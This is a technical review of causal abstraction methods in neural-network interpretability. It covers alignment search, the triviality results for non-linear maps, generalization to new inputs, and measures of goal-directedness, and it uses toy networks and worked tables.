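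Some values never occur at all, such as $h_2 = 2$ in the toy network. The output would be higher if $h_2$ were 2, but this has no bearing on how the network gets from x to y, so an explanation of its ordinary behavior can leave it out. Someone who wants to modify the network can't ignore such counterfactuals. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping a single direction has roughly the same effect as a small edit to the network's weights. They suggest that this is why researchers have managed to change a fact by editing layers where the model doesn't seem to store it. In their account, the edit creates a new pathway and leaves the old one in place.

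## Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) usually looks for a rotation of the activations, but the definition of an exact abstraction allows any invertible alignment map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task abstracts any network that solves it if the map has no other restrictions. The match holds for every interchange intervention, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

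### What the theorem assumes

The proof needs five assumptions:

- You can list the possible inputs one by one, as you can with texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so each layer identifies the input.
- From every layer, the network can reach every possible answer if you choose the right activations.
- The network has enough units to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
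- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1, if its activations are exact real numbers. The hand-built equality network doesn't satisfy it, since the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 both give four zeros in its first layer. The incorrect algorithm that compares a with c failed on a swap between these two inputs, and no map could make it pass, because the swapped activations are identical. Some false explanations fail when a network discards information, but language models seem to discard very little.

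### A map that does the algorithm's work

Suppose the algorithm has one intermediate variable, V, and the inputs are numbered. The map turns the activations for input 7, for example, into the code (7, 7). The first number represents V, since the input determines V's value, and the second isn't mapped to any variable. A swap takes the first number from the source input's code and keeps the second from the base input's code.

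| Code | What it identifies | Activations the map converts it back to |
|---|---|---|
| (7, 7) | Input 7, nothing swapped | The network's own activations for input 7 |
| (12, 12) | Input 12, nothing swapped | The network's own activations for input 12 |
| (12, 7) | Input 7, with V from input 12 | Unused activations that lead to the algorithm's answer |

The code (12, 7) identifies both inputs, which is enough to determine what the algorithm would output. The map can contain a lookup table that pairs each mixed code with activations that produce this output. No single input has a mixed code, so the table never affects ordinary runs. For algorithms with several steps, the proof goes through the network layer by layer and uses the spare units to carry earlier values forward.

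With this map, the algorithm runs inside the lookup table, and the network only turns the chosen activations into an answer. Checking that the swapped-in activations stay close to natural ones wouldn't reveal this. If the network gives an answer by a clear margin on some input, changing the activations slightly doesn't change the answer, so the table can use activations that are almost identical to natural ones.

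The fifth assumption, that the network can do the task, matters only when nothing is swapped. In that case, applying the map and then its inverse changes nothing, so the network gives its own answer. A network that can't do the task can therefore give the algorithm's answer after every swap between different inputs.

### Matching networks that have learned nothing

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. To see whether training can find one, Sutter and colleagues repeated the DAS experiment on the equality task, with random vectors as symbols and a network of three layers with 16 units each. They compared rotations with non-linear maps, which were invertible neural networks.

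With rotations, IIA for the equality variables dropped substantially in the third layer, but non-linear maps scored almost perfectly in all three layers. The drop depended on the kind of map, so it may not show where the network makes its comparisons. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% even in an untrained network, compared with 50% for guessing.

They also tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, on indirect object identification. In this task, which Makelov and colleagues' study also used, a model completes a sentence with the name that appeared only once. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, IIA was perfect for untrained models of all four sizes, down to 31 million parameters. After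 training, it was somewhat lower for the two smallest models.

The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly along with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end. An IIA of 100% with a powerful map is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything.

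### One network, many explanations

Many explanations can fit the same network even without such powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logic functions, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They first looked for circuits that reproduce the network's behavior by themselves, then for ways to interpret each circuit as logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. They also started from candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that matched them, and found 159 perfect matches, counting only minimal ones.

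One unit can have several interpretations. For example, a unit that adds two binary inputs takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible input pairs. It computes "or" if values above 0.5 count as true, and "and" if only values above 1.5 do.

"Exclusive or" has only four inputs, which leaves little to distinguish one explanation from another. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when a network learned several tasks, but more in larger networks. In part of a network that recognizes handwritten digits, they still found 3,209 circuits. They argue that having many explanations may not matter if the goal is only to predict and control a network, but that understanding how it works requires stricter criteria.

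A similar problem affects steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that many different vectors have nearly the same effect. Researchers can identify a unique vector if they make further assumptions, for example that the vector is sparse or that results agree across several layers.

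### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers had a version of this dispute decades earlier. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam proposed that a physical system runs a program if you can map its states to the program's states so that the transitions match. Putnam himself in 1988, and John Searle in 1992, argued that this definition is trivial. Suppose a rock passes through four slightly different states in four minutes, and a program alternates between A and B. If you label the rock's first and third states A and its second and fourth states B, then by this definition the rock has run the program.

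David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the mapping must also get the causal structure right. Each component of the program's state must correspond to a part of the physical system, and the parts must affect each other as the components do. The match must also hold for states the system never enters. The labels on the rock don't meet this standard, since they cover only what actually happened.

Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem is a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's, because its map gives the right answer after every swap, a causal requirement that the rock doesn't meet. But the map's coordinates need not be parts of the network in any ordinary sense. The proof wouldn't work if each variable had to correspond to its own group of neurons, but that rule would be too strict for trained networks such as the one whose equality variables appeared only after a rotation.

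### Allowing only linear maps

Linear maps are a natural compromise because they can find variables spread across many neurons but can't contain a lookup table. The Pythia results support using them, since linear maps worked well only once the model had learned the task.

This restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly, but some don't. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that encode a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude. In 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly. If one does, a linear search could miss a variable the model uses.

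Linear maps can also find variables that a model doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The paper adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. It shows how a linear map could still make gender appear to control whether the verb is "is" or "are".

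For example, suppose the gender neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman". A separate direction controls the verb and is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. A swap along the diagonal between them takes the sum of the two values from the source and keeps their difference from the base. With singular subjects throughout, the results are:

| Base | Source | Verb direction after the swap | Model's verb | Verb if gender controlled it |
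|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | man | −1 | is | is |
| man | woman | 1 | are | are |
| woman | man | −3 | is | is |
| woman | woman | −1 | is | are |

In the second row, a difference in gender has turned into a change in number. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, in which the map joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. The model normally uses this steering direction, unlike the dormant unit in Makelov and colleagues' example. In the second row, it ends up at 1, the ordinary value for a plural subject.

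This false explanation is easy to catch. It fails the last row, because swapping between two sentences about women changes nothing and the model still answers "is". Its IIA is therefore 75% if all four combinations are equally common. But this check works only if the false algorithm gives wrong answers in ordinary runs.

Sutter and colleagues report that DAS found parasite features in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. So even though restricting maps to linear ones blocks the proof of the 2025 theorem, a high IIA can still be misleading.

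### Testing the map on new inputs

A lookup table works only for the inputs it lists, so a map that relies on one should fail on new inputs. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with test sentences that shared no names with the training sentences. They could no longer find a working map for the untrained model. For the trained model, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear ones did reasonably well.

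This is the best evidence that a learned match can reflect something about the model. It also shows that the choice of test inputs matters a lot, since new sentences with familiar names didn't distinguish the trained model from the untrained one.

Memorization is easier to see in the equality task. One of the algorithms stores the first symbol and computes everything else later. Non-linear maps stayed near 50% for this algorithm, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists if its assumptions hold. A map trained on 1,000 examples reached over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it didn't get above 55% even on the training data. The network's activations differed for every input tested, but often by tiny amounts, so the map probably lacked the capacity to separate them all.

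Geiger and colleagues' conclusion from these experiments, that the maps are strikingly hard to learn, holds for this algorithm but not for the two that store equality variables. Non-linear maps matched those two almost perfectly.

A map can also generalize to new inputs while computing part of the algorithm itself. If a layer stores a and b separately, a flexible map can compare them, and the comparison will be correct even for symbols that weren't used to fit the map. The untrained equality networks may be an example, since their scores of over 80% were measured on new random vectors. Testing on new inputs can reveal that a map memorizes, but not whether the network or the map makes the comparison.

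### Charging for complexity

Another option is to allow non-linear maps but penalize them for complexity. The lookup table would receive a very large penalty because, with 1,000 inputs, it needs a separate entry for each of 999,000 mixed codes. A rotation of 16 activations, by contrast, takes only 120 numbers to specify.

In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, simpler maps could achieve a good match as training progressed. An eight-layer map was enough from the start. A four-layer map also did well, apart from a dip around step 1,000, while maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. The complexity of the simplest successful map is therefore a better indicator of what the model has learned than the highest IIA any map can reach.

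It is hard to decide how much complexity is too much. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful probe can learn a task itself instead of showing what the network has learned. Researchers proposed remedies such as testing whether the probe could also learn arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring the length of its shortest description, but none of these settled the argument.

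A fixed limit on the map's complexity would also work badly for simple algorithms, because a map needs very little computation to compare two symbols. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network is a more useful check, because it shows how much of the score the map can produce when the network has learned nothing. Sutter and colleagues suggest deciding case by case, using linear maps if there is reason to think the network stores the relevant variables linearly, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity.

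### Asking what the parts represent

Geiger and colleagues allow even unrestricted maps in their definition of implementation. They say a network implements an algorithm if you can redescribe the network with an invertible map and then group the new variables into a constructive abstraction. They argue that such a map gives complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms, and that you can change one variable without disturbing the others.

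That control means little for the lookup table, because anyone who can set a layer's activations to produce any answer can make the network imitate any algorithm, including one unrelated to how it normally works.

They agree that a true claim about implementation can still be a poor explanation. Their example is a circuit for the equality task with two intermediate variables. $D_1$ records whether a equals b, and $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four symbols. The output copies $D_2$. Nothing in this circuit separately compares c with d, but you can recover that comparison by checking whether $D_1$ equals $D_2$:

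$$E_1 = D_1, \qquad E_2 = 1 \iff D_1 = D_2$$

This redescription is invertible and makes the circuit an implementation of the usual algorithm. But intervening on it is awkward, because setting $E_1$ to 0 requires holding $D_1$ at 0 and also rewiring $D_2$ to compute whether c and d differ. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exactness guarantees agreement under corresponding interventions but doesn't determine where the low-level model represents each variable.

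One might therefore require the parts of a network to represent what the algorithm's variables stand for. Geiger and colleagues use three criteria for representation. A part must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. In the algorithm, $E_2$ meets all three because it depends on whether c equals d, it affects the answer, and setting it to the wrong value produces a wrong answer.

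These criteria do not clearly exclude the lookup table. The first number in its code carries all the information about the input, and whether the network uses it depends on what counts as use. In ordinary runs, no part of the network uses that number as V. But if a successful swap is enough to show use, as it is on Geiger and colleagues' account, the lookup table meets the criteria.

It is also hard to say when a network misrepresents its input. Suppose a network treats one particular pair of different symbols as equal and gives a wrong answer. Under an algorithm with a variable that is 1 only when the symbols are equal, the network misrepresents this pair. But another algorithm, whose variable is also 1 for this pair, fits the network perfectly and leaves no error to explain. To say that the network made a mistake, you have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well.

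Geiger and colleagues conclude that an explanation is good when it helps predict what a system will do in new situations. They expect an algorithm to help with this only if its variables correspond to things the system itself uses, which may rule out different maps for different systems.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks work in the same way, which can be studied without first describing how they work. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

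Nobody can list all those networks, so they use samples. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task, which should leave its interpretation intact. They then compare activations, treating two networks as close if a linear transformation can turn one's activations into the other's. Each round asks two questions: whether a variant of the first network is closer to its own family than to the second network, and the same with the roles reversed. If s is the number of yes answers in n rounds, the score is

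$$\text{Congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the two families are indistinguishable, about half of the 2n answers are yes, so s is close to n and the score is close to 1. If every variant is closer to its own family, s is 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks from each. Networks from the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between networks from different sorting programs, and only 0.01 between networks from sorting programs and networks from counting programs. Congruity therefore also reflected how similar the programs were, although all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

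Earlier studies had found one circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. Two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva couldn't determine why. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one.

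The theorem applies to this method too, because with unrestricted maps, all algorithms for a task would have the same implementations and so count as equivalent. Sun and Toneva avoid this by comparing activations linearly, so their results depend on the same assumption as ordinary DAS. For pretrained models, they also need to know which components don't matter, and they take these from a published circuit. Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that a different circuit might have worked equally well.

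## Does the abstraction predict the network on new inputs?

People who rely on a network usually care most about inputs that nobody has tried. An explanation can pass every test on one set of inputs and be wrong about another, even if the first set contained no rare errors to miss and the alignment map didn't overfit.

### Two inputs that are always equal

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a tiny network that has two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The unit $X_3$ copies $X_1$, $X_4$ copies $X_2$, and the output $X_5$ copies $X_3$, so only $X_1$ affects the output. But suppose the test set contains only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

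The proposed explanation is a chain in which $Y_2$ copies $Y_1$ and $Y_3$ copies $Y_2$. The alignment pairs $Y_1$ with $X_2$, $Y_2$ with $X_3$, and $Y_3$ with the output, but $X_2$ is the wrong input for $Y_1$. The test intervenes on the middle variable and compares the results.

| Input ($X_1, X_2$) | Middle variable | Network's $X_2, X_3, X_5$ | Chain's $Y_1, Y_2, Y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | left alone | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
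| 0, 0 | set to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | left alone | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | set to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 (new) | left alone | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The two models agree in the first four rows, so the chain passes. On the new input (0, 1), the chain predicts 1, but the network outputs 0.

The test misses the mistake because the chain has no variable between $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. If you added one and aligned it with $X_4$, you could swap its value from (1, 1) into (0, 0). The chain's output would change to 1, but the network's would stay at 0. Swapping $X_2$ alone would also reveal the mistake, but that is the same as running the network on (0, 1).

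In the discussion below the post, one commenter objects that an explanation of typical behavior can be useful even if it fails on unusual inputs, and that it should just state which inputs it covers. Here, that means adding the condition $X_1 = X_2$. Another commenter points out that no test on a fixed set of inputs can guarantee how a network behaves on other inputs. For any network, you can construct a second one whose output is identical on every tested input but higher by 1 on a new input.

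The post's author agrees that the condition makes the chain's predictions correct, but replies that the chain still misdescribes how the network gets its answers on (0, 0) and (1, 1), because $X_2$ does nothing on those inputs either.

The reply is right, because "$X_2$ causes the output" means that changing $X_2$ alone would change the output, and the condition excludes that change. With the condition attached, the chain correctly summarizes the network's outputs, but you can't use it to determine which input matters.

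The condition is easy to state for two inputs, but many properties of a text occur together, and a researcher may not know which of them the explanation depends on. The classifiers that Li and colleagues trained in *Bucketing the Good Apples* can help because they predict which inputs an explanation fits, but they learn this from the same kind of inputs as the original test.

### Networks that choose a different rule

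Training data can contain the same ambiguity. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to decide whether strings of brackets were valid. Every valid training string had properly nested brackets, and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore label them all correctly either by checking the nesting or just by counting each kind of bracket. The two rules disagree on strings such as ")(", which has one bracket of each kind in the wrong order.

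Every network got at least 99% of familiar strings right, but on new strings some counted brackets and others checked the nesting. A small third group accepted any new string that started with an opening bracket. That rule would mislabel half of the invalid training strings, so these networks must have used a different rule on familiar strings. An explanation that was perfect on familiar strings would therefore have described a rule that these networks didn't apply to new ones.

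Li, Kaufmann and colleagues then tried to predict each network's rule from its activations on familiar strings. In some networks, certain attention heads separated positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. These networks usually applied the nesting rule to new strings.

Ablations showed that some of these heads suppress the nesting rule, although their presence predicted that a network would follow it. The effects of removing a head were also only weakly correlated between familiar and new strings. A causal test on familiar data can therefore poorly predict what a component does on other data, even when a correlation predicts it well. But finding the correlation required comparing hundreds of networks trained on one task, and researchers rarely have hundreds of versions of a large language model.

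### Simplified models that stop matching

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found that simplified versions of a network can match it on familiar data but diverge from it on new data. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of brackets, nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network must find the most recent bracket that is still open. Its attention head does this by comparing a list of numbers at the current position (the query) with a list at each earlier position (the key).

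One study simplified a transformer trained on strings of brackets by reducing its queries and keys to the few dimensions that captured the most variation across 1,000 training strings. With four dimensions, the simplified network made almost the same predictions as the original on new strings with familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. When brackets were nested more than 10 deep, the original got about 75% right. It often succeeded at depths 11 and 12, where a simplified version with eight dimensions did worse.

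Another simplification made each position attend only to the earlier position with the highest score. This version matched the original network except on deeply nested strings, where it was slightly more accurate, so someone who studied it would have overestimated the original's accuracy on those strings.

The gap also appeared in four-layer networks trained to predict the next character in Java code. Simplified versions matched them less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, especially when the next character closed a bracket or repeated an earlier name. For repeated names, simplifying a single attention head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on an unfamiliar language. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right bracket.

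A likely reason for the gaps is that the dimensions that vary most on familiar data aren't always the ones that matter on new data. The simplified bracket networks seemed to track whether the nesting depth was odd or even but lose finer detail. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows the same problem in a network that had learned one easy and one hard feature. Keeping two dimensions was enough to identify the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one was at chance with fewer than four.

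Friedman and colleagues compared predictions and attention patterns but didn't test their simplified networks with interchange interventions. Some of these networks might have failed such a test even on familiar data. The results are therefore stronger evidence against trusting matching outputs than against trusting causal abstraction.

### Checking whether the mechanism still works

The best evidence for causal abstraction comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a question correctly after the wording, language or format changed.

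In one task, Llama has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The algorithm compares the price with each bound and then combines the results. Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find directions for the algorithm's intermediate variables. Their main method, **counterfactual simulation**, then works as follows:

1. Run Llama on the new question and record a variable's value.
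2. Insert this value into runs on familiar questions that Llama answered correctly.
3. Check how reliably those runs now give the answer that the algorithm predicts.

If they do so reliably, Llama probably computed the variable properly on the new question, and its answer is more likely to be right.

The score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The second task is indirect object identification, the name-completion task that Makelov and colleagues used.

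| Task and change | Predictor | Familiar questions | Changed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, new currency format | Llama's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| | Probe on the last token | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| | Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |
| Names, new language | Llama's confidence | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| | Probe on the last token | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| | Counterfactual simulation | 0.999 | 0.997 |

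In the price task, the probe was the best of these predictors on familiar questions but the worst on changed ones. The score for counterfactual simulation fell much less. Across five tasks with two changes each, counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten cases. On an instruction-following task with longer prompts, it scored 0.860, below the 0.931 for Llama's confidence.

Counterfactual simulation makes a more limited kind of prediction than the puzzle requires. It needs Llama's activations on the new question, so it checks whether a known mechanism still works there. The algorithm alone isn't enough to predict which questions will break the mechanism. When the mechanism does break, the method predicts that Llama will answer wrongly, but not which wrong answer it will give.

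A later test on computer code had mixed results. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked two language models to judge their own programs, then tried to predict which judgments were right. They trained the predictors on one programming language and tested them on another. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe on only six dimensions found by DAS scored 0.728, compared with 0.668 for a probe on all the activations at one layer and 0.643 for the model's confidence. For gpt-oss-20b, no causal method was significantly better than the best alternative.

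The trained predictors did worse when the type of problem changed than when the language changed. Campos and colleagues trained predictors on algorithmic puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that call software libraries. For Qwen3-Coder, all the trained predictors scored below 0.5, while the model's confidence scored 0.552.

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) didn't show which directions would help predict whether the model was right either. In three layers of gpt-oss-20b, swaps changed the model's judgment as intended in 91% to 95% of cases, but probes on those directions predicted no better than probes on random ones. Directions can therefore control a judgment without indicating whether it is right. In two earlier layers, IIA was only 54% to 64%, yet the probes predicted better than those on random directions. Huang and colleagues also found that prediction improved with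 IIA only until IIA neared 100%. They suggest that some early variables are so easy to compute that the model gets them right even when its final answer is wrong.

### What kind of evidence is enough?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability claims often fail on new inputs because they go beyond the causal evidence for them. They use Pearl's three levels and the example of a model that refuses harmful requests:

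- **Association.** A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations. This shows that the information is present, but not that the layer produces the refusal.
- **Intervention.** Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts. This doesn't show that researchers have found the only refusal mechanism, or that the change will work against a new kind of jailbreak.
- **Counterfactual.** On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, a particular change would have made the model refuse. This doesn't extend to other prompts without a model of the mechanism.

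Even when a claim and its evidence are at the same level, several explanations may fit the evidence equally well but make different predictions in other cases. Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to state which quantity they are measuring, which interventions they allow, and which explanations they can't tell apart with their evidence.

Joshi and colleagues also classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported, depending on how they interpret verbs such as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the field's unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable findings.

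Their advice would help with the puzzle, because listing the explanations that fit the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) would show that $X_1$ and $X_2$ fit equally well. But stronger causal evidence isn't enough by itself. The chain correctly predicts the result of every intervention on its middle variable and still fails on (0, 1). The bracket networks also show that evidence from the lowest level can predict behavior on new inputs when ablations are misleading.

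To claim that an abstraction holds on new inputs, we need a reason to expect the same mechanism to operate on them. Joshi and colleagues recommend using the theory of transportability, which studies when a causal effect measured in one setting also holds in another. The low-level model stays the same because the network's weights are the same for every input, but the high-level model can stop fitting because new inputs can activate parts of the network that familiar inputs didn't. It is an open question whether transportability theory can predict this. Joshi and colleagues propose testing it on edits to a model's knowledge, by predicting which prompts an edit will affect before making it.

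### Building in tolerance for change

Another approach is to look for an abstraction that stays accurate when the inputs change. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, propose a middle ground between exact and uniform transformations. They call a distribution of outside influences an environment. Nobody can collect data from every environment, as a uniform transformation would require, so their version has to match only for those within a distance ε of the observed one:

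$$\min_{T}\ \max_{\rho:\ W(\rho,\hat\rho)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{i}\big[e(T,\rho,i)\big]$$

T translates low-level values into high-level ones, $\hat\rho$ is the observed environment, and ρ is a shifted one. The Wasserstein distance W measures how far the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The error e is the mismatch between the two models after intervention i. Training alternates between shifting the data to make the average error as large as possible, within the limit ε, and adjusting T to reduce it. When ε is 0, this is ordinary training for a single environment, and as ε grows, the result approaches a uniform transformation.

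A version of the puzzle shows why this can help. Suppose the inputs can be any numbers, the output equals $x_1$, and we predict it with $w x_1 + (1-w)x_2$. When the two inputs are equal, every value of $w$ gives perfect predictions. If someone then shifts $x_2$ by $δ$, the error is $|(1-w)δ|$, so only $w = 1$, which ignores $x_2$, keeps the error at zero for every shift.

Felekis and colleagues tested their robust method on simulated systems, battery manufacturing data and colored images of digits. With heavy noise added to the images, ordinary training had an error of about 22,200 and the best competing method had an error of 471. Their method had an error of 215 with the ε they recommend on theoretical grounds, and 48 with the best ε they tried. On the battery data, it reduced the error only from 320 to 268, with standard deviations of over 140.

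In the simpler simulations, ordinary training was slightly more accurate than the robust method when nothing had changed. The robust method's accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of ε. In a simulation of lung cancer diagnosis, Felekis and colleagues deliberately paired some interventions with the wrong high-level counterparts. Ordinary training had an error of 306, while the robust method had an error of 459 with the recommended ε and 304 with the best one. They identified the best ε from its performance in the evaluation, which someone preparing for an unknown change couldn't do.

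The method also handles only linear translations. It requires knowing the causal graphs of both models and how their interventions correspond. A network's own graph is known, but the high-level graph is usually what researchers are trying to find. The protection extends only to the chosen distance, so an unexpected kind of input can still fall outside it.

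## Does goal-directedness carry over?

A high-level model can describe a network as an agent that picks its actions to reach a goal. That description includes what the network would do if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change it if the firm learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

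*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this contrast to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, if its actions influenced the world differently.

### Changing the rules of the world

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse sometimes slips in the opposite direction. Cheese is on one of the two outer squares. The mouse's best policy depends on how often it slips and where the cheese usually is:

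| Mouse moves as intended | Cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Chance of cheese if it goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 75% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| 25% | 90% | 70% | 30% |

A mechanism variable represents the rule that sets another variable. Here, the mechanism variables are the slip probability, the cheese probability and the mouse's policy. If the mouse adapts, the causal graph has arrows from both probabilities to the policy. Causal models usually assume that changing one mechanism does not change the others, but agents violate this assumption.

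The same approach can separate goals from means. The mouse's position matters only as a means, because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got cheese. The cheese counts as the goal because the mouse adapts to where the cheese is, even though nothing further depends on getting it.

These tests require changes that the mouse can learn about. If you move the cheese for only one trial, after the mouse has settled on a policy, the mouse has no chance to adapt. The move has to be permanent, and the mouse needs many more trials.

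Kenton and colleagues' definition has the awkward consequence that a neural network trained by reinforcement learning counts as an agent together with its training process, but generally not on its own. Training rewards the network for good actions and adjusts its weights accordingly, but once training ends, the weights are frozen and the policy generally can't adapt. They treat thermostats the same way. If a heater started cooling the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one.

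### Why swapping activations can't test this

An interchange intervention changes a network's activations but not its weights. Suppose a network has learned to reach cheese by pressing a left or right button. These interventions might show that one direction in its activations represents which side the cheese is on and controls which button the network presses. If someone then rewires the buttons so that each moves the network the opposite way, the frozen network presses the same buttons as before and moves away from the cheese. If it were retrained with the new wiring, it would learn to press the other button.

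Swapping activations cannot show what retraining would do. If someone copied a trained network's weights into a second network by hand, the two would have the same interchange intervention accuracy for every algorithm, even though only the original has a training process that would have adapted.

Causal abstraction can handle some changes of mechanism. Geiger and colleagues define soft interventions, which replace a variable's mechanism with another function instead of fixing its value. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) extends Beckers and Halpern's τ-abstraction to such changes, and proves that the obvious extension leaves the meaning of a soft intervention on the high-level model ambiguous. But in a soft intervention, the experimenter replaces the mechanism directly. Testing for agency involves changing one mechanism and seeing whether another changes in response, so the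 model needs arrows between mechanisms.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, avoid mechanism variables altogether. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. Their score, **maximum entropy goal-directedness** (MEG), measures how much better a goal predicts the system's actions than random guessing does. For a single decision, it is

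$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \pi_\beta(D\mid S) - \log\tfrac{1}{n}\Big], \qquad \pi_\beta(d\mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,U(d,s)}$$

D is the action, S is what the system observes, n is the number of possible actions, and U is the expected utility of an action. The policy $\pi_\beta$ describes how we would expect a system with this goal to behave. It is random when β is 0 and almost always optimal when β is large. The score uses whichever β best predicts the observed behavior.

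Suppose a mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes there 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gets ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions, and so does a mouse that always avoids it, because β can be negative. The score is 0 for any goal that the mouse's actions can't affect.

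The goal that best predicts a policy may differ from the goal the policy was optimized for. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for reaching a goal region in a small grid. The goal-directedness score for the true goal was 37.8 with one goal square but only 18.9 with four, since a larger region is easier to reach by accident. For the best-fitting utility function they found, the score was 34.3 with one square and 35.4 with four. With four squares, the policy always headed for the nearest ones, so a narrower goal described it better than the true one.

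The choice of variables also affects the score. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would mean little. Merging values can make random behavior look goal-directed. Suppose a mouse picks at random among four doors, three of which lead to cheese. With four possible actions, its score is 0. Since the three cheese doors have the same effect, an exact abstraction can merge them into one action. The mouse now takes the cheese action 75% of the time, and its score rises to 0.13. A score computed on the high-level model may therefore not hold for the low-level one.

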